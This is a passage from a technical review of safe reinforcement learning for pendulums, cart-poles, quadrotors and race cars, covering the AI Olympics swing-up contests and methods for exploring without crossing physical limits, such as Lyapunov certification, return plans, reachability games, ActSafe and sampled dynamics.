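| EvolSAC | 0.52 | 0.00 (none) | 0.07 (2 of 10) |

MC-PILCO had the lowest acrobot score in simulation and the highest on the real machine. Its team trained it on recordings from the real pendulum, which included effects that the organisers' equations left out. They also added random disturbances to the simulated particles during planning. AR-EAPO, which uses no model, rewards varied behaviour as well as success. During training the pendulum therefore kept leaving the upright position and swinging up again, so the policy practised recovering from many states. HistorySAC received recent velocities as an extra input so it could infer the masses from the motion, as RAPTOR's memory does for quadrotors,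 but this was not enough on the real acrobot. The EvolSAC team could not attend to tune its controller on site, which partly explains the controller's low scores.

The third contest, in 2025, required controllers to swing the pendulum up from any starting state. *Average-Reward Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Global Policy in Double Pendulum Tasks* (2025) describes the disturbances as significantly stronger than before. Burchard and Stark's planner, which replans from each new measurement, won both categories, according to DFKI's *3rd AI Olympics with RealAIGym at ICRA 2025*. They describe it in *Real-Time Model Predictive Control for the Swing-Up Problem* (2025). Turcato, Calì and colleagues entered MC-PILCO again, as described in *Learning global control of underactuated systems with Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025). On the real acrobot, it scored 0.57 and kept the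 pendulum up for 35 of 60 seconds, according to DFKI's *ICRA 2025 Acrobot Real System Results*. VIMPPI, another planner, scored 0.36, so planning with equations did not always beat learning.

### An unfamiliar machine in 2026

The fourth contest came closest to the problem of unknown dynamics. DFKI's *Benchmarking Global Swing-Up Policies on CloudPendulum Hardware* explains that teams worked over the internet on real pendulums whose parameters they did not know. The torque limit was 0.15 newton-metres. The organisers planned to change the masses or lengths before the final and to count the time spent adapting as part of each 300-second trial. The teams had so much trouble in the qualifying round that the organisers kept the same machines instead.

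In the final, a controller's score was the time the tip spent in the top tenth of its height range above the shoulder, averaged over 16 trials on four machines. After the tip had stayed there for three seconds, disturbances could push the pendulum away. Two teams reached the final, and both identified the parameters of the physical equations, then used the equations to plan in real time. The University of Patras team won both tracks, as its lab reports in *Our lab wins both tracks of the 4th AI Olympics with RealAIGym* (2026).

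Karydakis and Chatzilygeroudis (2026), in *Real-Time Nonlinear MPC via Sequential Quadratic Programming with Structure-Exploiting ADMM*, describe the winning controller. In their own tests of ten 60-second runs per condition, both the pendubot and the acrobot swung up every time. The pendubot recovered from every disturbance, but the acrobot recovered from disturbances in only seven of ten runs. The paper's parameters help explain the difference. With the outer link hanging down, a shoulder motor needs about 0.09 newton-metres to hold the inner link horizontal, which is within the limit, so the pendubot can lift that link directly, while the acrobot's elbow motor cannot.

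To protect the machines, Karydakis and Chatzilygeroudis planned with stricter limits than the platform's. They used 0.1 newton-metres and 20 radians per second for the pendubot, and 0.08 newton-metres and 25 to 30 radians per second for the acrobot. They say this kept violations infrequent.

The other finalists also took precautions while collecting data. Li, Konkala and colleagues (2026), in *System Identification and acados-Based NMPC for Swing-Up Control*, kept the torque below 0.06 newton-metres and aborted a run when a joint approached 40 radians per second. Two fast test runs without a speed guard nearly reached that speed in less than a second, and the computer stopped both. Ten later runs with a guard peaked at about 20 radians per second, and the computer stopped none of them. The team needed only 53 seconds of recordings to fit twelve parameters, about as much data as PILCO needed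 in simulation.

Even a well-fitted model was accurate only for a short time. Five per cent of its predictions were wrong by more than 0.8 degrees after one time step of 5 milliseconds, and by more than 12 degrees after 0.4 seconds. Li and colleagues therefore planned only 0.36 seconds ahead along a swing-up path they had calculated beforehand. During development, they also applied a torque of up to 0.005 newton-metres at the free joint, roughly enough to cancel its friction. In four pendubot runs without this torque, the pendulum left the planned path within 0.35 seconds, though they could not establish that friction was the cause.

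The organisers tested Li and colleagues' controller, with the help switched on, on four machines. The acrobot stayed up for an average of about 150 of 300 seconds on two of them and never scored on the other two. The pendubot scored on all four and did best on the machine the data came from. Small differences between similar machines may therefore greatly affect performance, although the records do not show which model the controller used on each.

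Safety limits ended seven of these 32 trials. In six, a joint exceeded 50 radians per second, the limit that Li and colleagues give for the platform, and in one the measured torque was twice the permitted value. Their planner had a speed limit of 20 radians per second, but it could exceed this at a heavy penalty, and one successful acrobot run had reached 35. The platform's checks stopped a trial only after a measurement crossed a limit.

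## An upright pendulum that tries only what it can recover from

The safety checks on the double-pendulum platform stopped a trial only after a measurement had crossed a limit. That can be too late for a pendulum balancing upright, because a weak motor can't bring the rod back once it has tilted too far. Several research groups have therefore built learners that try a control only after calculating that the machine could recover from it.

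### The ability to return

Exploration theory usually assumes ergodicity, meaning that a learner can get from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, informally describe an ergodic environment as one where "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". The assumption fails for a helicopter, which cannot fly back to where it started after a crash. They contrast this assumption with how a novice pilot learns, by barely lifting the helicopter off the ground, putting it down again, and staying low enough that switching it off is still safe.

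Their definition of safety is the ability to return. The learner leaves a home state and explores with a policy π until someone recalls it at a time T that it does not know in advance, for instance because the fuel is running low. It then switches to a return policy ρ. The exploration policy is safe at level p if some ρ exists for which

P(reaching home after following π until T and then ρ) ≥ p

The probability covers both random events and model uncertainty. The learner has to use a single return policy for all the plausible dynamics. If the way home leads through one of two passages and the learner doesn't know which, it may be stranded even though a way home certainly exists. Moldovan and Abbeel also show that safety is a property of policies rather than states. In one of their examples, two policies pass through the same state, but one is safe and the other is certain to end in a trap.

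Deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so Moldovan and Abbeel impose a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. This condition uses the average of the plausible dynamics and subtracts a penalty for every uncertain step.

They tested this on a simulated rover exploring two square kilometres of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could enter craters it couldn't leave. An explorer with no safety condition soon got stuck in one. At a safety level of 0.98, the rover learned 2.4 times as much about the terrain, measured by the fall in the map's entropy. At 0.70 it learned 11 times as much, but that level allows up to a 30 per cent chance of never getting home. Without the penalty for uncertainty, the rover did as badly as with no safety condition.

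The same approach works when a Gaussian process predicts the terrain. In a simulation in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), a rover that had to avoid unsafe steps and be able to return explored over 80 per cent of the area it could safely reach. Without the requirement to be able to return, it quickly reached a place with no safe path to its next target.

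### The angle at which gravity wins

For an upright pendulum, the torque limit determines which states allow a return. If the rod is at rest at an angle ψ from upright and the motor pushes back with its full torque u_max, the rod still falls when

m g l sin ψ > u_max

*Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (2016) contains an early version of the pendulum experiment. The pendulum weighs 0.15 kilograms and is half a metre long, so gravity exerts a torque of 0.74 newton-metres on it when it is horizontal. A copy of the code, notebook.community's *inverted pendulum*, limits the motor's torque to exactly half of this, 0.37 newton-metres. Gravity's torque is proportional to the sine of the tilt and reaches this limit at 30 degrees from upright, so the motor cannot raise a resting pendulum that has tilted further.

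For a moving pendulum, the limit also depends on speed. Ignoring friction, a pendulum that passes upright at more than 128 degrees per second will fall even if the motor brakes with full torque from that moment. At a tilt of 20 degrees, it will fall if it is moving outward at 42 degrees per second. A pendulum tilted by 40 degrees can still recover if it is moving back towards upright at more than about 40 degrees per second.

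A policy's region of attraction is the set of states from which the policy brings the system back to its target without leaving the set on the way. A learner can use data to locate the region's boundary, and a better policy can expand the region toward the limit set by the motor. But recovering a pendulum at rest at 35 degrees would require a stronger motor or a lighter rod, however much data the learner has.

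A controller could swing a fallen pendulum back up by pumping energy into it. Treating a fall as a failure makes the pendulum a stand-in for machines that break when they fall.

### Certifying a region

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, start with a policy that balances the pendulum only near upright. They also start with a rough model h of the dynamics, and a Gaussian process learns its error e from data:

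f(x, u) = h(x, u) + e(x, u)

This kind of learning is impossible if the dynamics can jump between neighbouring states, because a measurement at one state would then give no information about the states around it. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore assume a known limit on how fast the dynamics change with the state and the control. They also assume that the system has no random disturbances, although the measurements may be noisy.

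The Gaussian process supplies a best prediction μ and a standard deviation σ for every state and torque. The method needs error bounds that are calibrated, which means that with high probability

|f(x, u) − μ(x, u)| ≤ β σ(x, u)

for all states, torques and times at once. Every function within these bounds counts as plausible dynamics.

To prove that the pendulum returns, the computer checks that a Lyapunov function v, which is zero at the upright rest position and positive everywhere else, falls at every step. The computer does not know the next state exactly, so it calculates the highest value that v could have there and requires

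v(μ(x, u)) + L β σ(x, u) < v(x) − M

Here u is the torque the policy applies, and L is the steepest slope of v. The computer can check only the points of a grid, so the margin M covers the states between them, and it can be smaller when the grid is finer.

For example, suppose L = 1, β = 2 and M = 0.02, and v is 0.50 at the current state. If the model predicts a next value of 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.03, the worst plausible value is 0.46. This is below 0.48, so the state passes. With a standard deviation of 0.06, the worst plausible value would be 0.52 and the state would fail, even though the predicted value is the same.

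The certified region consists of all states with v ≤ c, where c is the largest number for which every grid point in the region passes. One failed grid point rules out any region that contains it, because a pendulum that starts farther out might reach the failed state on its way back.

### Measuring only inside the region

The learner may now experiment with torques its policy wouldn't choose. It may apply any torque after which the worst plausible value of v is still at most c. In the example, if c is 0.60, a torque that might raise v from 0.50 to as much as 0.55 is permitted. The pendulum moves away from upright for a moment, but the policy is certified to bring it back from the state it reaches.

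The learner picks the permitted pair of state and torque where the bounds on v are widest. The policy drives the pendulum there, and the new measurement narrows the bounds. States just outside the region may then pass if they had failed because σ was large, so c can rise and the learner can measure farther out. The learner also adjusts the policy to lower the predicted cost, with a penalty for breaking the condition on v. If the new policy has a smaller certified region, the learner can go back to the old policy.

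Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every certified region lies inside the policy's true region of attraction and no measurement takes the system out of it. For an idealised version of the method, they also prove that, after a finite number of measurements, the learner certifies a region at least as large as one certified by a learner given the outcome of every safe experiment almost exactly. Both learners use the same Lyapunov function, and a poorly shaped one can leave out large parts of the true region.

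In the simulated experiment, the rough model underestimated the pendulum's mass and ignored friction. The starting policy, designed for this model, therefore pushed too weakly and had only a small region of attraction. The improved policy was a neural network with two layers of 32 units. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown considerably and still lay inside the true region of attraction, which the simulator could calculate. The improved policy balanced the pendulum far better than the starting policy, and the pendulum never fell during learning.

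The earlier methods on pendulums and carts needed at least a few failed trials, so learning without any is an advance. But the task was much easier than a swing-up. The pendulum began near its target with a working policy, and the rule for choosing measurements assumes that the learner can reach every state in the region. On a real pendulum, reaching a particular angle and velocity may take several attempts.

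### Plans with a way back

Berkenkamp and colleagues certify a whole region before the learner uses it. A controller can instead check at each moment that it has one safe way back. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) introduced such a method. An extended version, *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019), tested it on a cart-pole.

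The designer supplies a safe controller and a small safe set of states from which that controller keeps the system within its limits forever. At every time step, the computer looks for a short plan that stays within the limits and ends in the safe set under all plausible dynamics. It carries out the first control input and plans again. If it cannot find a new plan, it follows the rest of the old one to the safe set, where the safe controller takes over.

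To cover all the plausible dynamics, the computer surrounds each predicted state with an ellipsoid, an oval region that should contain the true state. If the present ellipsoid has radius r, the next prediction can be wrong by up to

β σ + K r + ½ C r²

The first term is the model's uncertainty at the centre of the ellipsoid. The second accounts for variation in the unknown part of the dynamics across the ellipsoid, at a rate of at most K, and the third accounts for the curvature C of the known part. These ellipsoids also cover the case in which every error points the same way, which PILCO's forecasts do not.

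Ellipsoids grow quickly with each step, which limits how far ahead the computer can usefully plan. When Koller and colleagues let a simulated pendulum explore around upright, return plans of four steps gave the most information. A one-step plan let the pendulum go only one step outside the safe set. With five steps, the last ellipsoid was often too large to fit into the safe set, especially early on, when the model was poor.

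The return plan is too short to judge progress towards a distant goal, so the computer also makes a longer plan for the task, using ordinary forecasts like PILCO's, and requires both plans to begin with the same control. Choosing the best control for the task and then replacing it with the nearest safe one can leave the system stuck. In a small example from Koller and colleagues, the best control is unsafe and the nearest safe one is to stand still, so the system never moves, although a good safe control is available in the other direction.

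In the cart-pole test, the pole started upright and the cart had to travel 4.6 metres, to a point only 40 centimetres from the end of the rail, without the pole hitting the floor. Koller and colleagues repeated the experiment six times, with eight episodes each time. For comparison, they removed the return plan and kept only chance constraints along the task plan, similar to those Kamthe and Deisenroth used for their wall. With the two-step return plan, no episode failed.

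| Length of the task plan | Failed episodes, chance constraints only | Failed episodes, with return plan | Final cost, chance constraints only | Final cost, with return plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 87.5% | 0% | 282 | over 1,000 |
| 10 steps | 10.4% | 0% | 164 | 661 |
| 15 steps | 18.7% | 0% | 153 | 163 |

The cost depends on the cart's distance from the goal and leaves out failed episodes. With the longest task plan, adding the return plan prevented every crash and made the final result only about 7 per cent worse. With shorter task plans, the learner was safe but made much less progress. Without a return plan, short plans led to crashes because they did not account for the later consequences of a control. The longest plans also failed sometimes, apparently because the computer could not find any plan that met the constraints and had nothing to fall back on.

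Forty-eight episodes without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of about 6 per cent, even if the episodes count as independent.

### A game against the unknown force

A region of attraction is a narrow definition of safety because it requires the system to settle at a target. It also ignores limits such as a floor or a wall unless someone adds them. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) requires only that the system stay within its limits, and uses reachability analysis to find the states from which it can.

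They treat everything the model leaves out as a force d and imagine an opponent who controls it. The opponent tries to push the machine across a limit, and the controller tries to prevent this. Let ℓ(x) be the distance from state x to the nearest limit, negative once the machine has crossed it. The value of the game is

V(x) = the smallest ℓ the machine ever reaches from x, if both sides play as well as possible

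The safe set contains all states where V is zero or more. A controller that can keep the machine safe against the worst force within the bounds can also keep it safe against the real force, provided the real force is within them. Inside the safe set, the learner may therefore apply any control. When the machine reaches the edge of the set, the game's optimal control replaces the learner's.

Suppose a quadrotor is half a metre above the floor and falling at 2 metres per second. According to its model, full thrust should slow it by 5 metres per second squared, but that figure could be wrong by 1.5. In the worst case, it slows by only 3.5 and needs 57 centimetres to stop, so this state is outside the safe set. If flight data reduce the possible error to 0.5, the worst-case stopping distance shrinks to 44 centimetres and the safe set grows to include this state.

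Fisac and colleagues tested the method on real quadrotors flying up and down in a room. In one experiment, the learner began in mid-air with all its control weights set to zero, so it let the quadrotor drop. The safety controller took over at the edge of the safe set, applied full thrust and held the aircraft just above the floor. The quadrotor never crashed, but the safety controller had to keep intervening for a while, which slowed learning because the recordings did not show what the learner's own commands would have done. After about 40 seconds the learner managed to climb away from the floor, and after 60 seconds it roughly followed the intended path, whose lowest point was 10 centimetres above the floor.

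This is closer than the pendulum simulations to what an engineer would want, which is a real aircraft that learns from scratch without damage. But the quadrotor had to learn only its vertical motion, because another onboard controller kept it level. The researchers had also measured its thrust on a scale beforehand.

In a second flight, a Gaussian process updated the bounds on d. The first update, after ten seconds of data, made the bounds too narrow and the safe set therefore too large. Fisac and colleagues had included a check for such errors. As new measurements arrive, the computer recalculates the probability that d lies within the bounds at the present state. If it falls below a threshold, the safety controller takes over, even well inside the safe set. This check kept the quadrotor away from the floor until an update based on 20 seconds of data gave better bounds.

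The researchers switched on a fan near the floor, creating a disturbance that the model did not include. Without the check, the quadrotor struck the ground repeatedly, but with the check it backed away and avoided the windy area for the rest of the flight. This version of the check has only a local guarantee, which covers the next moment of flight. A version with a guarantee for all time has to evaluate the probability at many states jointly, and the available numerical methods could handle only about 25 states.

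### If the error bounds are wrong

The fan experiment exposes a weakness that all these methods share, since a proof about every plausible dynamics is worthless if the true dynamics are not among them. For the Gaussian process, Berkenkamp and colleagues use a theorem that sets

β = B + 4s √(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

Here s describes the measurement noise, γ is the most that the measurements so far could have revealed about the unknown function, and δ is the permitted probability of failure. B limits how complicated the unknown part of the dynamics can be, and the designer has to supply it. The designer cannot prove from recordings that B is large enough, because the dynamics might behave unexpectedly between the recorded states.

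The theorem's bounds are also wide, so Berkenkamp and colleagues and Koller and colleagues both replaced β with a fixed value of 2 in their experiments. For a single normally distributed prediction, the resulting interval contains the true value about 95 per cent of the time. The chance that every prediction's interval does so at once is lower, and neither group calculated it. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge that their condition then holds with high probability for each state separately, not for all states together. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the methods work on these simulated machines, but weaker evidence for the high-probability guarantee.

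*Computationally and Sample Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2025) widens or narrows the error bounds on a model's predictions according to how accurate recent predictions were. This kept a simulated pendulum safe with each type of model tested.

Normally distributed random disturbances have no upper limit, so given enough time they would push a pendulum out of any region. Koller and colleagues assume a system without such disturbances because it is hard to design a safe controller for a system that has them.

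### Where the starting policy comes from

All of these methods need something safe to start from. Berkenkamp and colleagues criticize earlier work, including García and Fernández's, for relying on backup policies that are safe everywhere without explaining how to find them. Berkenkamp and colleagues' own method needs a policy that has to work only near the target, which is a much weaker requirement because most models are accurate there.

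The designers still have to decide how far "near" extends. In the 2016 version of the pendulum experiment, the rough model used a mass of 0.1 kilograms instead of the true 0.15. With the lighter mass, the motor could have held the pendulum at up to 49 degrees, and the region the model predicted to be safe included states from which the real pendulum would fall. The learner was safe because the designers had it begin with a much smaller region, within 5 degrees of upright and at speeds of up to 10 degrees per second.

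Koller and colleagues designed the safe controllers for their pendulum and cart-pole from the true equations, simplified near upright. This is reasonable for testing the planner, but the designer wouldn't have those equations for an unfamiliar machine. The zero failures in their table therefore show how the method performs when a safe controller is available from the start, as the method assumes.

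*Bayesian Safe Learning and Control with Sum-of-Squares Analysis and Polynomial Kernels* (2020) removes the need for the designer to provide a safe policy or a Lyapunov function. The designer supplies only a simplified model that is accurate near upright and some knowledge of the form of the remaining terms, and the method computes a controller and a safe region. On a pendulum with the same 30-degree limit, learning extended the certified range to 16.5 degrees either side of upright, which leaves almost half of the allowed range uncertified.

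### Too many states to check

Grids are practical only for machines with few state variables. The grid in the copied pendulum code has 500 values for the angle and 500 for the velocity, or 250,000 points. At the same resolution, a cart-pole's four state variables would need 62.5 billion points, and a helicopter's twelve would need about 2 × 10³². The reachability method also solves its game on a grid, which is one reason Fisac and colleagues' quadrotor learned only to move up and down.

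Berkenkamp and colleagues reply that the check does not have to run in real time, since a certified policy can be used indefinitely, and they suggest using a fine grid only where necessary. Fisac and colleagues point to methods that split a large system into loosely connected parts and analyse each separately. Both suggestions help, but they have to make up a factor of 10²⁷ between the pendulum and the helicopter. A helicopter is also hard to split into parts because its motions are closely coupled.

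Koller and colleagues avoid the grid. Their method only follows the ellipsoids along one plan, so the computation grows far more slowly with the number of state variables. However, the ellipsoids are deliberately too large, which rules out many safe plans. *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (2025) instead uses a finite number of complete functions drawn from the Gaussian process. Its method balanced a simulated pendulum while keeping it within all its limits.

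Others check a random sample of states instead of a grid. *Safe Interactive Model-Based Learning* (2019) represents a pendulum's safe set with a neural network and tests it on 5,000 simulated samples. If all of them pass, probably no more than about 0.06 per cent of the set is unsafe, however many state variables there are. But the learner could still enter that unsafe part. The paper also states that one step of its exploration method has no formal guarantee, because a fast system or a large control could carry the machine past the safe level before the controller responds.

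## Swing-up under limits on speed and track

Berkenkamp and colleagues' pendulum started near upright and only had to stay there. Two later studies set a harder task, swinging up a hanging pendulum without letting it turn too fast. The 2026 version limits the pendulum to 6 radians per second and requires a cart-pole's cart to stay within 1.5 units of the centre of its track. A swing-up needs both speed and space, so good policies tend to run close to these limits.

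### A budget for every trial

As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, and Vignola and colleagues state the test as a constrained Markov decision process, a decision problem that scores danger separately from reward:

maximise E[ Σₜ r(xₜ, uₜ) ] subject to E[ Σₜ c(xₜ, uₜ) ] ≤ d

Here r is the reward, c is a safety cost that counts only dangerous behaviour, and d is the limit on that cost, which applies however high the reward is.

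Many algorithms for such problems ensure only that the final policy meets the constraint, so they may violate it in earlier trials. Safe exploration requires the policy used in every trial to meet the constraint, even early on, when the learner knows little about the dynamics.

The two studies set the limits differently. As and colleagues count only the pendulum's speed above 6 and allow a total of zero. For the cart, they count any distance beyond 0.5 from the centre and allow a total of 0.75 per trial, so it can be 0.1 beyond that line for seven time steps but not eight. Vignola and colleagues count all of the pendulum's speed, with a limit of 6, and all of the cart's distance from the centre, with a limit of 1.5. These limits presumably apply at each moment, not to the sum, because a pendulum turning at 3 radians per second would reach a total of 6 in two time steps.

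### How much room the speed limit leaves

Under a limit of 6 radians per second, Gymnasium's one-metre rod can swing up only if the motor adds energy during the last rise, because coasting to the top requires 7.7 radians per second at the lowest point. A uniform rod of any mass would have to be at least 1.67 metres long to coast up within the limit.

With the motor at full torque, the rod has to pass the lowest point at no less than 5.0 radians per second to reach the top, and at no more than about 5.8 to avoid breaking the speed limit just afterwards. The test pendulum may have different dimensions, which would change these numbers.

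The limit also means that a learner can't simply add energy on every swing, as Perkins and Barto's safest learner did. After two swings at full torque, the rod in Gymnasium's pendulum rises to 122 degrees from hanging straight down. Even with the motor off, it then reaches 6.8 radians per second on the way down, so the learner has to brake during the descent or push less on the swing before it.

Switching off the motor is safe only if the rod stops within about 102 degrees of hanging straight down. From higher up, the motor has to brake the fall. Full braking is enough on this rod, because the fall then follows the slowest successful rise in reverse and peaks at 5.2 radians per second.

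### Adding policies to a safe set

As and colleagues' method, ActSafe, starts with a set of policies known to be safe and gradually adds others. Let P(π′) be the highest safety cost that a policy π′ could have under any plausible dynamics, and let D(π, π′) limit how much the cost could rise if the machine followed π instead. A new policy π joins the set if some member π′ satisfies

P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d

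Suppose the budget is 10 and a known policy's worst plausible cost is 7. A variation that adds at most 2 is allowed, but one that might add 4 is not. If new data then lower the known policy's worst plausible cost to 5, the second variation is allowed too. Learning about policies that are already safe therefore makes others available.

For a fixed number of trials, ActSafe ignores the reward and runs the safe policy that should visit the most uncertain states. This resembles OPAX, which explores only to improve its model but has no safety limit. ActSafe then looks for the safe policy with the highest reward. As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every trial stays within the budget and the final policy is close to the best one reachable in a given number of expansions of the safe set. The number of exploration trials the theorem requires grows at least as the sixth power of the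 trial's length, so doubling the length requires at least 64 times as many trials.

Nobody can list all the safe policies for a pendulum, so the experiments used an approximation. They simulated each plan many times with random draws from a Gaussian process and took the highest cost. A large penalty discouraged plans whose highest cost exceeded the budget.

After ten exploration trials, the computer used the learned model to plan a swing-up. ActSafe had stayed within the limits on both the pendulum and the cart-pole. OPAX broke the limits, as did a version of ActSafe that planned with only the average model. ActSafe itself ended with a lower reward than either of them, which As and colleagues attribute to its pessimism.

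A limit can also help exploration by keeping the learner out of useless states. On a cart-pole task with camera images as input and a reward only when the pole was near upright, ActSafe learned a good model in 1 million steps, while OPAX needed 1.25 million. However, As and colleagues gave their image-based learners 200,000 steps of initial data, during which they did not count violations of the limits. They consider safety impractical for an untrained neural network without prior knowledge.

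### Handing over to a cautious policy

ActSafe's rewards can be arbitrarily poor while it explores. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) avoids a separate exploration stage by starting with a safe but mediocre policy, called the prior policy, which might come from a simulator or old recordings.

Before each action in a trial, the computer makes a pessimistic forecast of the remaining safety cost if the learner takes the action and the prior policy then takes over. If this forecast plus the cost so far is within the budget, the learner takes its action. Otherwise, the prior policy acts instead. For example, with a budget of 10 and a cost of 4 so far, a forecast of 5 allows the action because the total is 9, but a forecast of 7 brings the total to 11, so the prior policy acts.

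Finding the worst plausible dynamics for this forecast would take too much computation, so Wendl and colleagues use the model's best prediction and add a penalty for uncertainty at each step. They prove that a large enough penalty makes the forecast at least as high as the true worst case.

The learner practises in simulations that stop whenever the prior policy would take over. At that point it receives a low estimate of the reward the prior policy would still earn. This encourages the learner to find a safe route with a higher reward, if one exists, instead of triggering the handover. A bonus for visiting uncertain states, like SOMBRL's, improves the model during the same trials.

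With high probability, every trial stays within the budget, and for suitable models the learner's average shortfall from the best safe policy tends to zero. As the model improves, the pessimistic forecast falls, so the prior policy interrupts good behaviour less often.

The proof requires that, from every state, the prior policy's future safety cost be no higher than that of the best policy that meets the budget. This requirement is strong because it covers even states that the prior policy would never enter by itself. Koppejan and Whiteson's helicopter crashed because their fallback policy, which hovered well, could not recover from a bad state.

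In one simulated test, a controller learned to swing up a cart-pole using three consecutive 64-by-64-pixel black-and-white images as input and a prior policy trained on different dynamics. It stayed within its safety budget and came close to the best possible reward. For the simulated tasks, Wendl and colleagues usually averaged the cost over 128 trials, so individual trials may have exceeded the budget.

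They also tested the method on a real radio-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The prior policy came from a simulator. In five repetitions, the car stayed within the safety limit throughout learning and ended up earning about twice the prior policy's reward.

### Testing a policy on sampled dynamics

Vignola and colleagues replace the search for the worst plausible dynamics with a limited number of samples. Their method works as follows:

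1. Before the first trial, the computer draws a number of complete functions from the Gaussian process. Each is a possible version of the machine's dynamics.
2. After each trial, it narrows the error bounds and moves any part of a sampled function that lies outside them to the nearest bound.
3. It simulates each candidate policy in all the sampled versions and rejects the policy if the safety cost exceeds d − Δ in any of them, where Δ is a safety margin.
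4. It also rejects policies that would teach it too little. The model uncertainty along the predicted path has to add up to at least a set minimum.
5. Among the remaining policies, it runs the one with the highest predicted reward.

Exploration ends when no safe policy meets the minimum in step 4. The computer then drops the minimum and chooses the safe policy with the highest predicted reward.

The safety proof requires only one sampled version to be close to the real machine. If the budget is 10 and Δ is 1, an accepted policy has a cost of at most 9 in every version. If the cost in the closest version differs from the real cost by at most 1, the real cost is at most 10. The computer doesn't have to identify the closest version. Moving functions to the error bounds doesn't invalidate the proof as long as the real dynamics lie within those bounds.

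It is hard to draw enough samples to include a close one. Suppose a random function has a 1 in 150 chance of being close enough for one state variable. A pendulum has two state variables, so the chance of being close enough for both is 1 in 22,500, and it takes about 67,000 draws to have a 95 per cent chance of at least one such sample. A cart-pole has four state variables and would need about 1.5 billion draws. The margin Δ also grows with the square of the number of time steps.

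Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the required number of samples can be large, and they used only 30. Their main experiments also drew fresh randomness at every step instead of following complete functions. This made the comparison with ActSafe fairer but meant that the theorem did not cover these experiments. In a separate comparison, complete functions drawn as in the first step also led to no violations and earned nearly the same rewards. Redrawing the functions after each trial led to small violations on the cart-pole.

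The minimum in step 4 replaces the exploration bonus that Wendl and colleagues add to the reward. A bonus changes the objective in every trial, whereas the minimum has no effect if the policy with the highest reward is already informative enough, as it was in the first pendulum trial. The method learned the swing-up faster than two versions of ActSafe that only explored for their first three or five trials. Setting the minimum too high can end exploration early because no safe policy meets it.

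Vignola and colleagues repeated each experiment five times with different random seeds. Their method stayed within the pendulum's speed limit and the cart's track limit, and earned close to the best possible rewards. When they applied the limits only to the average model, the learner broke them in both tasks. Five repetitions without a violation are still compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate of up to 45 per cent per repetition. The comparison with the average model is stronger evidence that testing several versions of the model prevents violations.

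The method needed no initial data for the pendulum, but for the cart-pole it needed some before it could find a safe first policy, probably because nothing pulls a moving cart back to the centre. The absence of violations covers only the trials after this initial data collection, so someone still has to collect that data safely.

Vignola and colleagues used the same kind of race car as Wendl and colleagues and started with 25,000 recorded steps, about seven minutes of driving, from a safe but mediocre policy. They replaced the Gaussian process with five neural networks, to which the theorem does not apply. The safety cost was the energy lost in collisions, and the budget allowed light contact with the tyres. In three repetitions of 75 trials each, the car improved on its first policy and stayed within the budget. A version that averaged the five networks' cost estimates had higher collision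 costs.

### Good policies that no safe path reaches

Despite the guarantees of near-optimal performance, a learner that runs only safe policies may never discover a better one if every route to it passes through unsafe policies.

Gymnasium's rod can illustrate this. Consider policies that pass the lowest point at a chosen speed, push at full torque on the way up and switch off the motor if the rod stops short of the top:

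| Speed at the lowest point | Result | Within the limit of 6? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3.8 rad/s | The rod stops below 102 degrees and swings back | Yes |
| 3.8 to 5.0 rad/s | The rod stops higher up and falls back at up to 7.6 rad/s | No |
| 5.0 to 5.8 rad/s | The rod reaches the top | Yes |

A cautious learner would start in the first row and raise the speed a little at a time. It would have to stop at 3.8, although the policies in the third row are safe and successful. Jumping straight to them would require accurately predicting swings higher than any it has tried.

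The learner can avoid this problem if it can also change what the motor does after a failed rise. It can learn to brake the fall while the swings are still low, then raise the speed. With full braking, even a rod that almost reaches the top falls back at no more than 5.2 radians per second.

Vignola and colleagues' theorem therefore compares the final policy only with policies that can be reached from the starting ones along a continuous path of safe policies. Every policy on the path must meet the budget with a margin. A smaller margin can connect regions of safe policies that would otherwise be separate, but it requires a more accurate model. On Gymnasium's rod, a margin of more than 0.8 radians per second would rule out both the braked fall and the swing-up.

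The gap can limit performance, but the safety guarantee holds on both sides of it. Their learner came close to the best reward on both tasks, so the gap did not stop it there. For manoeuvres that are dangerous to do halfway, a demonstration could help by providing a starting policy on the far side of the gap. Abbeel and colleagues' helicopter did not have to attempt partial flips first, because the pilot had demonstrated a complete one.

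### Learning without going back to the start

All three methods reset the machine to a starting state after each trial. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for resets by letting the machine learn during one continuous run.

Like Koller and colleagues' return plans, the pessimistic part requires every plan to end in a known safe set under all plausible dynamics. The optimistic part requires the same plan to reach an informative state under at least one of them. The machine must be able to return to the safe set, but it does not have to do so before continuing.

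The real machine may miss the informative state because the learner does not know the true dynamics, but the learner can still learn about them from the trial. Suppose the motor torque of Gymnasium's pendulum is known only to be between 1.8 and 2.2 newton-metres. A single push from hanging would lift the rod to between 43 and 54 degrees, and the whole range is safe. The learner plans as if the rod will reach 54 degrees. If it stops at 49, the learner can infer that the torque is 2.0 newton-metres.

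Prajapat and colleagues use this argument to prove that the model becomes accurate enough in finite time, while the machine stays within its limits throughout with high probability. They then add a reward and explore only as much as the task requires. The limits apply at every moment, which is stricter than limiting the average violation per trial.

The proof assumes bounded noise, and the noise limits how accurate the model can become. The proof also covers only policies that can be reached from the starting ones along a path of safe policies. Prajapat and colleagues tested the method on car racing and on a drone flying through obstacles.

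### Changing one action at a time

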